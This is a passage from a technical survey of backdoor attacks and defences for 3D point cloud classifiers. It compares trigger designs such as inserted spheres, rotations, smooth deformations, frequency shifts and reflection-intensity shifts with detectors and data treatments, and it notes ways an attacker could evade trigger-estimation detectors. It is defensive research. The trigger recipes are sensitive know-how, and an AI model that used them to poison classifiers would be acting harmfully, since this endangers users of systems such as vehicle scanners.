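The detector reports a backdoor if p is below 0.05. With these values of K and J, that requires G to be above about 0.9987.

J can be greater than 1 because a planted backdoor often spreads to other classes. If an attacker poisons chairs, the network may also misclassify objects from classes that resemble chairs when the trigger is present. Xiang and colleagues call this collateral damage, and in one attacked PointNet two source classes had abnormally high scores for the attacker's target class. The detector therefore fits its curve without any class that has the same estimated target as the top scorer. Otherwise the high scores would distort the curve and make each other look less abnormal. In the earlier image experiments, fitting the curve to all the scores cut the detection rate from 92% to 48% for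 one kind of attack and from 100% to 52% for another.

In a clean classifier, the highest score belongs with the others, so leaving it out biases the fit. The fitted tail is then too thin and p too small. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis corrected for this on images by fitting the curve conditional on all the included scores being lower than those left out. The point cloud paper does not mention this correction. Without it, a threshold of 0.05 would flag about 9% of clean classifiers instead of 5% if J were 1 and the 40 clean scores followed an exponential distribution, the simplest Gamma curve.

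### Results on eighteen classifiers

Xiang and colleagues tested nine ModelNet40 classifiers with backdoors planted by inserted clusters of points. Seven were PointNets, each with a different pair of source and target classes, one was a PointNet++ and one was a DGCNN. For each attacked classifier, they also trained a clean one with the same settings. The defender had ten clean clouds per class, none of them from the training data.

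The detector found eight of the nine attacks and identified the correct target class each time. It missed one PointNet attack (p = 0.054) and raised no false alarms on the clean classifiers. The table compares the full score with versions that leave out one or two of the measurements.

| Score | Attacked classifiers flagged | Clean classifiers flagged | Highest p, attacked | Lowest p, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
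| 1 / r_s | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 0.24 | 0.000008 |
| r_t / r_s | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 0.21 | 0.000009 |
| w / r_s | 8 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 0.22 | 0.007 |
| w · r_t / r_s | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0.054 | 0.093 |

When the detector used only the distance to the source class, it flagged four clean classifiers, so intrinsic backdoors are common enough on ModelNet40 to make that test unreliable. The clean PointNet++ had the lowest p-value of the four, 0.000008, so a threshold strict enough to avoid flagging it would have missed several attacks.

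Only the full score separates the two groups completely. Any threshold between 0.054 and 0.093 would have classified all 18 correctly, but that range is narrow and clear only in hindsight.

Including r_t can also hurt detection, since the score without it found the attack that the full score missed, with p = 0.014. The attacker's trigger in that case may have been relatively close to the target class's objects, which could easily happen because the attacker's search favours locations where an added point raises the probability of the target class.

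### Limits of the experiment

Nine clean and nine backdoored classifiers are too few to estimate error rates well. With no false alarms in nine tests, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 28% at the 95% confidence level. With eight of nine attacks found, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%. Even these ranges assume the classifiers are independent, but seven of the nine clean ones are PointNets trained with the same settings. The paper also does not describe a separate set of classifiers for designing the score, so the score may work better on these 18 than on others.

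The seven clean PointNets had p-values from 0.016 to 0.36 for distance alone, so whether an intrinsic backdoor stands out seems to depend on the training run or on which ten clouds the defender has.

Four of the attacked classifiers had p-values below 10⁻³²³, too small for the computer to represent. Each p-value comes from fitting a curve to at most 39 data points and extrapolating far beyond them, so these values show little more than that the results were far outside the usual range.

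The test also needs many classes. It could not work for the classifier in the KITTI experiments, which distinguished only vehicles from humans, because at most one score would be left for fitting the curve. A classifier for a car's scanner may have only a handful of classes, so someone checking it would need another way to judge what is abnormal.

All nine triggers were small spheres of points near the source class. An attacker who knew the test could make the backdoor look intrinsic by placing the cluster close to the surface of typical target objects, which would lower r_t. In the invented example, reducing the chairs' r_t from 0.40 to 0.05 lowers their score from 3.8 to about 0.48, below the lamps' score. An attacker could also lower w by using several trigger locations, so that the separate searches lead to different places. Each location would need its own poisoned samples, but eight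 samples were enough for a working backdoor in some of the earlier tests. Xiang and colleagues tested neither strategy.

Later work on point clouds has paid little attention to the detector. In their 2025 review of defences, Feng and colleagues cite only one work on trigger estimation. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* (2024) includes no trigger estimation methods in its list of defences, and the overview in *STONE* (2025) covers removing poisoned samples before training. The textbook chapter *Backdoors for 3D Point Cloud (PC) Classifiers* presents a post-training detector for inserted points and other point cloud backdoors. As of late 2026, there seems to be no independent replication of the 2021 results.

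### Separating natural from planted triggers in images

Research on images has gone further but has not produced a general criterion. *EX-RAY* uses an idea similar to r_t but compares features inside the network instead of positions in space. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a clean network that labels 78% of hummingbird photographs as juncos, another kind of bird, when a 25 × 25 pixel patch is added. The patch contains what look like a junco's eye and beak.

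EX-RAY first finds the smallest set of internal features that distinguishes the two classes, so that swapping those features between a hummingbird and a junco also swaps their labels. It then finds the set that distinguishes hummingbirds with the patch from those without it. If the two sets overlap strongly, the trigger consists of the target class's normal features, and EX-RAY classifies it as natural.

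In the second TrojAI round, ABS alone flagged 254 of 276 networks with polygon-shaped triggers, but also 218 of 552 clean ones. Adding EX-RAY as a filter reduced these counts to 198 and 19. The filter removed 91% of the false alarms but also 22% of the correct detections, which may be too large a loss for a defender who mainly fears missing an attack.

Nobody seems to have tried this comparison on point clouds. PointNet's global feature would be a natural place to try it, since an attacker's cluster may raise channels that are low for clean objects of the target class. But an attacker could choose a trigger made of the target class's own features, which EX-RAY would probably misclassify as natural.

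*TABOR* (2019), an extension of Neural Cleanse, used a simpler rule. It assumes that an attacker puts the trigger in a corner of the image, so it does not count a trigger that covers the main object as planted. The rule fails if the attacker puts the trigger elsewhere.

The strength of a trigger may also help show whether it was planted. The TrojAI evaluators optimised small patches on clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers, in the same form as the planted triggers. Excluding patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, none succeeded on more than 80% of images, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. Tao and colleagues found a much stronger natural trigger, a patch covering 0.9% of the image that made a clean, publicly available network assign 93.8% of the ImageNet validation images to a single class. The TrojAI networks had defences against adversarial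 changes, which may explain part of the difference. A strength threshold that works for one group of networks may therefore fail for another.

Tao and colleagues found 315 natural backdoors in 56 ordinary models, and every model had at least one. Existing scanners found at most 65. The researchers traced most of these backdoors to the composition of the training data. Retraining removed the ones they studied and lowered accuracy by less than 2%.

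Researchers also disagree about whether a natural backdoor should count as a false alarm. Liu and colleagues say it should, because natural backdoors are unavoidable between similar classes and a user can keep the model and work around them, whereas a planted backdoor is a reason to discard it. Tao and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit either kind, and can use a natural one without access to the training data. The answer depends on what the defender wants to know. A test that excludes intrinsic backdoors may show whether someone tampered with a classifier, but a classifier that passes can still mistake most chairs for toilets when a point is added at a particular position near them.

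### Theoretical limits

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that without strong assumptions, no one can distinguish a trigger from a feature already in the data. An attacker can use a rare but genuine feature as the trigger, and some features work as triggers without any poisoning. For example, adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

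The score r assumes that a planted trigger has a single location, away from the target class. Its results on ModelNet40 are good because the tested attacks mostly fit these assumptions.

Cryptographers have proved stronger results on the impossibility of detecting backdoors when the attacker controls more than the data. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm, even with full access to the network's parameters, can reliably distinguish the backdoored network from one drawn from a reference set of clean networks. The paper builds this set by adding small random noise to the parameters of one clean network, so the networks in it need not resemble those that ordinary training produces.

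*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures a backdoor's strength against the adversarial examples that an outsider could find without the secret key. One of the first backdoors designed to withstand inspection of the parameters was weak by this standard, because an outsider could efficiently find adversarial examples that worked better. The 2026 paper proves that its backdoors are exponentially stronger than what an outsider can find.

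These constructions require the attacker to modify the network directly or to interfere with the random choices in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes them from backdoors planted through data by this requirement. The constructions' guarantees therefore do not extend to an attacker who can only add 15 altered chairs to a training set.

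## Triggers of other forms and defences that skip trigger estimation

The search for one common point can find a backdoor only if adding a point activates it. Li and colleagues write triggers in a more general form that shows how much this leaves out. A cloud X, stored as a list of n points with three coordinates each, becomes

G(X) = (I − D) X A + D B,

where A is a 3 × 3 matrix that transforms every point and B is a second cloud. D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that marks which points of X the attacker replaces with points from B. An inserted ball uses B and D and leaves the other points where they are. A rotation uses only A. The single-point search varies only B, so it presupposes the form of the trigger.

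In the earlier example on a line, h(x) = (x, −x), and the object {1, 2, 5} has the global feature (5, −1). Suppose the attacker's trigger shrinks the object to {2, 2.5, 4}, which gives (4, −2), and the network learns to predict the target class whenever the first channel is below 4.5. No added point can activate this backdoor, because adding points never lowers a maximum. A search over every position for an added point would therefore find no trigger, and the classifier would look clean. Other deformations raise some channels, and an added point might partly imitate this effect, so the search might sometimes succeed.

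### Rotation

PointBA's second trigger rotates the whole object by 10° around its vertical axis. A point 0.5 from the axis moves only about 0.09. With 5% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded on 93% to 100% of test objects across four architectures and three datasets. Rotations of about 5° also worked well, but the success rate fell to 27.9% at the smallest angle tested.

Random rotation during training is the obvious defence against rotation triggers, because it produces correctly labelled objects at the trigger's angle. Li and colleagues found that it stops the attack only if it uses the same axis as the trigger. Gao and colleagues tested a 10° trigger and found attack success rates of 97.5% with training rotations between 0° and 10°, 11.7% with rotations up to 20° and 3.4% with rotations up to 360°. Feng and colleagues found that rotations up to 10° cut the success rate from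 96.7% to 7.7%, so the findings conflict on how wide the range must be.

### Smooth deformation and reconstruction

Gao and colleagues designed their own trigger, IRBA, to survive both rotation and outlier removal. It bends each object in three steps:

1. Pick 16 anchor points spread evenly over the object.
2. For each anchor, make a copy of the cloud that is rotated by 5° around all three axes and enlarged five times, with the anchor held in place.
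3. Move each original point to a weighted average of its positions in the 16 copies. An anchor at distance d has the weight exp(−d²/2h²), with h = 0.5, so nearby anchors count most.

The resulting distortion is smooth and differs from object to object. With 10% of the training set poisoned, the success rate was between 90.5% and 99.2% on four architectures and three datasets. After outlier removal and random rotation of the training data, it was still between 73.3% and 98.8%, while the success rates of PointBA's two triggers never exceeded 30%.

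Gao and colleagues also considered a defender who knows the attack method but not the attacker's settings, and who bends the training objects in the same way with random settings. This gave only partial protection, lowering the attack's success rate on ModelNet10 to between 55% and 91%, with clean accuracy around 92%.

Two studies disagree on how noticeable IRBA's distortion is. Participants in Gao and colleagues' study rated the likelihood of tampering at 1.4 to 2.4 out of 5, but IRBA scored 4.05 in a study by Feng and colleagues, who propose a competing trigger. The two groups probably did not produce the same deformation. Gao and colleagues measured a Chamfer distance less than half that caused by inserting a ball, while Feng and colleagues measured one 4.5 times the ball's.

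*iBA* (Bian, Tian and Liu, 2024) generates its trigger with a neural network. An autoencoder rebuilds each cloud by folding a flat grid of points into the object's shape. The rebuilt cloud, which looks similar but has faint grid-like textures and distortions, replaces the original as the poisoned sample. With 2% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded on at least 98.8% of objects against PointNet++, DGCNN, PCT and PointCNN. Against PointNet, the rate was 82.0% on ModelNet40 and 81.3% on ModelNet10.

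Bian and colleagues then tested the trigger on DGCNN. The success rate stayed above 99% under six kinds of augmentation and was 98.9% after outlier removal. It fell to 89.7% with DUP-Net's filter and upsampling, and to 88.3% with a low-pass filter.

### Graph frequencies and surface patches

Two other attacks change a cloud's frequencies. The attacker writes the coordinates as a weighted sum of the graph patterns that FreqCert also uses, adds a fixed vector to the weights and converts back to coordinates, which moves the existing points slightly. Each entry of the vector applies to a frequency instead of a particular point, so the same vector works for any cloud with the same number of points, in any order.

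IBAPC, an attack from 2024, changes the frequencies of the whole point cloud. Feng and colleagues measured its success rate at between 91.6% and 98.5%. Their own attack, SPBA, changes only parts of the surface. It divides the cloud into 32 overlapping patches of 32 points and picks the 16 where the curvature varies most, because people are less likely to notice changes there. It then adds the same small vector to the frequencies of each chosen patch, which moves about 44% of the cloud's points. SPBA's success rate was between 96.9% and 99.2% with 10% of the training set poisoned, and 96.3% on PointNet++ with 2.5% poisoned.

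Both attacks optimise the trigger and the classifier together, so the attacker has to control training. This requires a much stronger attacker than one who adds 15 altered chairs to a dataset. The attacker could be someone who trains a model for others or publishes a pretrained one, where the user gets only the finished classifier.

PointNet is harder to attack with subtle triggers than networks that examine local shape. Bian and colleagues report that a fine jitter trigger works on PointNet++ but not on PointNet or DGCNN, and that a trigger based on a diffusion model works on PointNet++ and DGCNN but not on PointNet. MirrorAttack, an earlier attack by the same researchers that also rebuilds the cloud, succeeded on 64.8% of ModelNet40 objects for PointNet and 99.1% for PointNet++, according to *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds*. SPBA's Chamfer distance was 24 times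 larger on PointNet than on PointNet++, partly because Feng and colleagues penalised point movement less on PointNet. With the same weak penalty on both networks, the distance was still 3.6 times as large on PointNet.

PointNet's insensitivity to small movements therefore gives some protection against this group of backdoors, although it gave none against an inserted cluster. This only forces the attacker to make a larger change, since SPBA still succeeded on 97.9% of objects.

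### Reflection intensity

Besides coordinates, some classifiers use how strongly each point reflects a scanner's laser light, and others use the direction the surface faces. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* describes SRBA, which adds a constant to such values for some of the points and leaves every coordinate unchanged. To choose the constant, the attacker briefly trains a substitute network for each candidate and compares the results, so the attack does not require access to the victim's model.

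With 5% of the training set poisoned, SRBA succeeded on 94.4% to 100% of objects across six architectures. On objects cut out of KITTI scans, where the trigger is a shift in reflection intensity, the lowest success rate was 98.4%. Changing only 100 points per cloud gave a success rate of about 80%.

A search for an added point varies only coordinates, so it would miss this trigger. A classifier that reads only coordinates, such as the standard PointNet, cannot respond to a change in intensity. A defender can therefore stop the attack by dropping the extra values, though the classifier would lose whatever accuracy they add. The attack's designers do not discuss this simple defence.

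### One sphere for several target classes

*STONE* uses an ordinary inserted sphere as its trigger, and the sphere's position determines the target class. The attacker can therefore choose the target at test time by placing the sphere in a different corner of the box around the object. With four target classes and 1% of the training set poisoned in total, the average success rate was between 94.4% and 99.1%. Using two spheres per target raised it to at least 99.3%.

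The attack works because the network's response depends strongly on location. Moving a sphere about 0.26 from its trained position, in a box with sides of length 1, cut the success rate to around 5%. Spheres in different corners therefore hardly interfere with each other.

The single-point search has the right form for this trigger, but the statistical test that follows it does not. Xiang and colleagues' test detects a source class whose score is abnormally high compared with the others. STONE and PointBA's ball work on objects of nearly every class, so all the scores may be high, leaving no outlier. With a single target class, the test would also exclude from its fitted curve every class with the same estimated target, which could remove all but one of the 40 scores. With four targets, separate searches for individual objects might find different spheres, which would lower the score further.

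The search could still be useful if the defender compared the estimated distances with those for other classifiers trained on the same task. That requires classifiers known to be clean, and the point cloud method was designed to work without them.

### One attack for evasion and backdoors

*Good Can Sometimes be Bad* (CVPR 2026) presents UAtt3D, an attack that works as both an evasion attack and a backdoor. The paper argues that attackers often do not know in advance whether they will have access to the training data, which calls for a backdoor, or only to the finished classifier, which calls for an evasion attack.

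UAtt3D resamples an object so that its points are spread very evenly over the surface. The even spacing can serve as a backdoor trigger. In an evasion attack, the attacker optimises the resampling to make a trained classifier fail. Existing methods were less effective when switched from one use to the other. Four backdoor triggers succeeded on only 9.2% to 23.7% of objects as evasion attacks, and two evasion methods reached about 59% as backdoors.

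When used as a backdoor with 5% of the data poisoned, UAtt3D succeeded on 92.1% of ModelNet40 objects with DGCNN, and on 91.3% of the real scans in ScanObjectNN. As an evasion attack, it succeeded on 99.4% of the real scans. Participants in a separate test chose the best-quality cloud from a group of four. They picked the UAtt3D version 81% of the times it appeared and an unaltered cloud 19% of the times one appeared, so human inspection is of little use against this trigger.

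Since the attack adds no points and leaves the surface nearly unchanged, the single-point search has no planted location to find. Resampling the cloud again as a defence left the backdoor's success rate above 93% on both DGCNN and PointNet++ for three of the four methods tested. The fourth, which inserts new points halfway between existing ones, lowered it to 66.2% on PointNet++ but had little effect on DGCNN. Adversarial training lowered UAtt3D's success rate by 9.5 percentage points.

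### Defences that use the training data

A defender with the training data can filter or augment it without knowing whether anyone has poisoned it. Feng and colleagues tested five triggers on the same network, PointNet++ on ModelNet40, so their results can be compared directly. The table gives the success rates. The researchers applied the first three treatments during training and applied outlier removal at test time.

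| Treatment | Inserted ball | Rotation | IRBA | IBAPC | SPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 96.7% | 98.3% | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| Rotation up to 10°, vertical axis | 99.0% | 7.7% | 97.7% | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| Rotation up to 10°, all axes | 99.1% | 30.5% | 92.8% | 95.9% | 97.2% |
| Small random movement of every point | 98.7% | 95.1% | 90.0% | 91.7% | 95.0% |
| Outlier removal | 46.5% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 95.1% | 97.4% |

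Each treatment weakens the trigger it resembles but does little against the other three. Outlier removal weakens the ball trigger, and rotation weakens the rotated-object trigger.

Combining treatments has a greater effect. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* applied up to seven at once to the KITTI training data, with PointNet as the victim model.

| Treatments | Inserted ball | Rotation | IRBA | MirrorAttack | SRBA |
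|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 62.8% | 74.3% | 86.1% | 98.7% |
| Outlier removal | 0.0% | 61.7% | 70.8% | 75.4% | 99.2% |
| Outlier removal and rotation up to 20°, one axis | 0.4% | 1.0% | 70.7% | 75.9% | 99.5% |
| The same with rotation up to 360°, all axes | 4.3% | 1.3% | 50.3% | 11.1% | 99.8% |
| All seven, adding scaling, shifts, deleted points and noise | 4.5% | 1.5% | 21.6% | 3.8% | 99.6% |

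The full combination stops or greatly weakens every trigger that changes the coordinates, but it lowers clean accuracy by about six percentage points, mostly because of the full rotations. The table does not include SPBA, IBAPC or UAtt3D. SRBA is unaffected because none of the treatments changes the reflection intensity.

Adding random noise to the intensity itself reduced SRBA's success rate to 83–84% when the attacker shifted 200 to 800 points of each cloud, and to 33% when the attacker shifted all 1,024. The researchers call this defence ineffective, but their results support that only when the attacker leaves some points unshifted.

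How well outlier removal works depends heavily on its settings, as in the earlier experiments with inserted clusters. *STONE*'s single sphere has about ten points. Deleting the ten most isolated points in each cloud cut the attack's success rate on ShapeNetPart to between 15% and 24%, but deleting only eight left it at about 100%. The two or so remaining points were evidently enough to trigger the backdoor, as the account of critical points suggests. When the trigger was two spheres, with about 20 points in total, deleting ten had no effect.

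Bian and colleagues used a filter that deletes any point with fewer than 50 neighbours within a radius of 0.1. Their trigger was an inserted ball of only about 20 points, so the filter deleted every trigger point that was not close to the object, and the attack's success rate fell to 0%. Against DUP-Net's two-neighbour filter, the same ball kept a success rate of 100%. An attacker can defeat the stricter filter with a larger ball.

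Other methods look for the poisoned samples. FLARE trains a network on the suspect data, divides the samples into two groups by their activations and treats the more stable group as poisoned. In tests by Feng and colleagues on DGCNN, it caught 62.0% of the rotated samples, 56.9% of those with the ball, 48.0% of IRBA's, 38.0% of IBAPC's and 29.8% of SPBA's. These rates are too low to make a dataset safe, since some attacks need only a handful of samples. Spectral Signature, which looks for unusual samples in a network's internal features, did not separate SRBA's samples from clean ones. After it cleaned the data poisoned by UAtt3D, the backdoor still succeeded on 87.2% of objects.

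### Defences that use the test inputs

Someone who runs a classifier without access to its training data can check each object for a trigger as it arrives. PointCRT, from 2023, does this by corrupting the object, since a strong trigger keeps producing the target class even if the cloud is damaged, while the prediction for a clean object changes sooner. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, records how consistently the predicted label stays the same under each one, and uses a second classifier to decide whether the object carries a trigger. It needs only the predicted labels from the suspect model.

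The second classifier is difficult to train because, as Bian and colleagues describe it, the defender adds the attacker's own trigger to some clean clouds and so must already know how the attack works. Even with this knowledge, PointCRT detects some triggers much better than others. The table gives its AUC for telling clouds with a trigger from clean ones.

| Trigger | AUC measured by Bian and colleagues | AUC measured by Feng and colleagues |
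|---|---|---|
| Inserted ball | 0.997 | 0.975 |
| IRBA | 0.960 | not compared here |
| IBAPC | not tested | 0.929 |
| iBA | 0.877 | not tested |
| Rotation | 0.760 | 0.778 |

The results fit the method's assumption. A ball trigger survives most corruptions, so the label stays fixed, while further rotation or added noise easily disturbs a small rotation trigger. Bian and colleagues found that a stronger rotation was easier to detect and a weaker version of iBA was harder to detect. An attacker can therefore avoid PointCRT by making the trigger fainter, though the attack then succeeds less often.

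STRIP uses a similar idea. It overlays the incoming cloud with several clean ones and raises an alarm if the prediction hardly changes. It detects the inserted ball, but the overlay destroys SRBA's shift in intensity, so SRBA's samples look like clean ones. STRIP also failed to detect UAtt3D.

Some defences try to remove a trigger's influence without deciding whether there is one. CloudFort (2024) divides a cloud into spatial regions, classifies each one and combines the predictions by vote. An inserted cluster occupies a small area, so it should influence few votes. The method should do little against a rotation, a deformation or a shift in intensity, because these triggers are present in every region. The certified defence PointCert has the same limit.

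PointCVaR, a risk-based outlier removal method (AAAI 2024), uses the classifier's gradients to estimate how much each point influences the output, then deletes the points whose estimated influence is extreme. Unlike an ordinary outlier filter, it can remove a trigger that lies close to the object's surface. It needs access to the model's parameters but no retraining.

Saliency maps expose the inserted ball, but for SPBA the map resembled that of a clean model, and for iBA the influential points were scattered over the object. A method that deletes a few influential points would probably stop the ball trigger but leave most of these other triggers in place.

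### Defences that use only the classifier

A user who suspects that a classifier has a backdoor can also try to repair it. Fisher Information guided Purification (FIP), published in 2024, uses the observation that a backdoored network tends to end up in a sharp minimum of the training loss, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss quickly. It fine-tunes the network on a small set of clean data towards a flatter minimum, while trying to preserve accuracy on clean inputs. Its tests cover several kinds of data, including point clouds.

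Fine-tuning's main advantage here is that it assumes nothing about the trigger's form. However, it does not show whether the model had a backdoor, and a user who does not know the trigger cannot easily check that the backdoor is gone. The backdoor may also survive if its trigger overlaps with features the network needs to classify clean objects.

Nobody seems to have tested any of the triggers in this section against a detector that examines only the trained classifier. The attack papers report tests of data treatments and of methods such as STRIP, PointCRT and Spectral Signature, which need samples that carry the trigger.

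Trigger estimation is more practical to extend to some trigger forms than to others, depending roughly on how many values the defender would have to search.

| Trigger | Values that define it |
|---|---|
| Inserted cluster, represented by one point | 3 coordinates |
| Rotation | 1 to 3 angles |
| Shift in reflection intensity | 1 |
| IRBA | 4 (angle, enlargement, number of anchors, h) |
| SPBA | 96 (32 frequencies × 3 coordinates) |
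| IBAPC | 3,072 (1,024 frequencies × 3 coordinates) |
| iBA | the weights of an autoencoder |

Searching for the smallest common rotation, or the smallest shift in intensity, would take about as little compute as searching for one point, and both changes are well defined for any cloud. But a rotation search would probably find many intrinsic backdoors. PointNet already misclassifies many objects rotated by up to 15°, so some clean classes are likely to have a small rotation that makes PointNet misclassify most of their objects.

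A defender searching for an SPBA trigger, and even more so an IBAPC trigger, has so many values to adjust that the search can also fool a clean network, as it can with image classifiers. For iBA, the search would need a generator that produces similar distortions, which is roughly what DISTIL does for images.

*Information Blackhole* plants backdoors in point cloud autoencoders instead of classifiers, so that the network turns an object containing the trigger into a shape the attacker chose. Every trigger search described so far counts changed labels, which autoencoders don't have. Autoencoders are harder to attack than classifiers because the compressed vector keeps traces of the original object, which often lead the network to rebuild that object instead.

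### LiDAR object detection

A trigger is a far smaller part of the input for a LiDAR detector, which processes whole street scans. Mirage's sphere makes up about 0.2% of a KITTI scan, less than a tenth of the share that a 32-point cluster has in a 1,024-point cloud. Because the sphere is near one object among many, a defender could not search for one location shared by all scans and would have to define the location relative to each object's box. Outlier removal is also harder to tune, since distant objects have few points and a strict filter may delete them along with the trigger. MOBA, a 2025 attack on LiDAR detectors, models how the trigger's material reflects light, because a trigger designed on a computer can fail when the real object reflects the laser differently. SRBA's success with reflection intensity suggests that this signal is a real weakness, although its KITTI tests used objects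 already cut out of the scans and did not include a detector.
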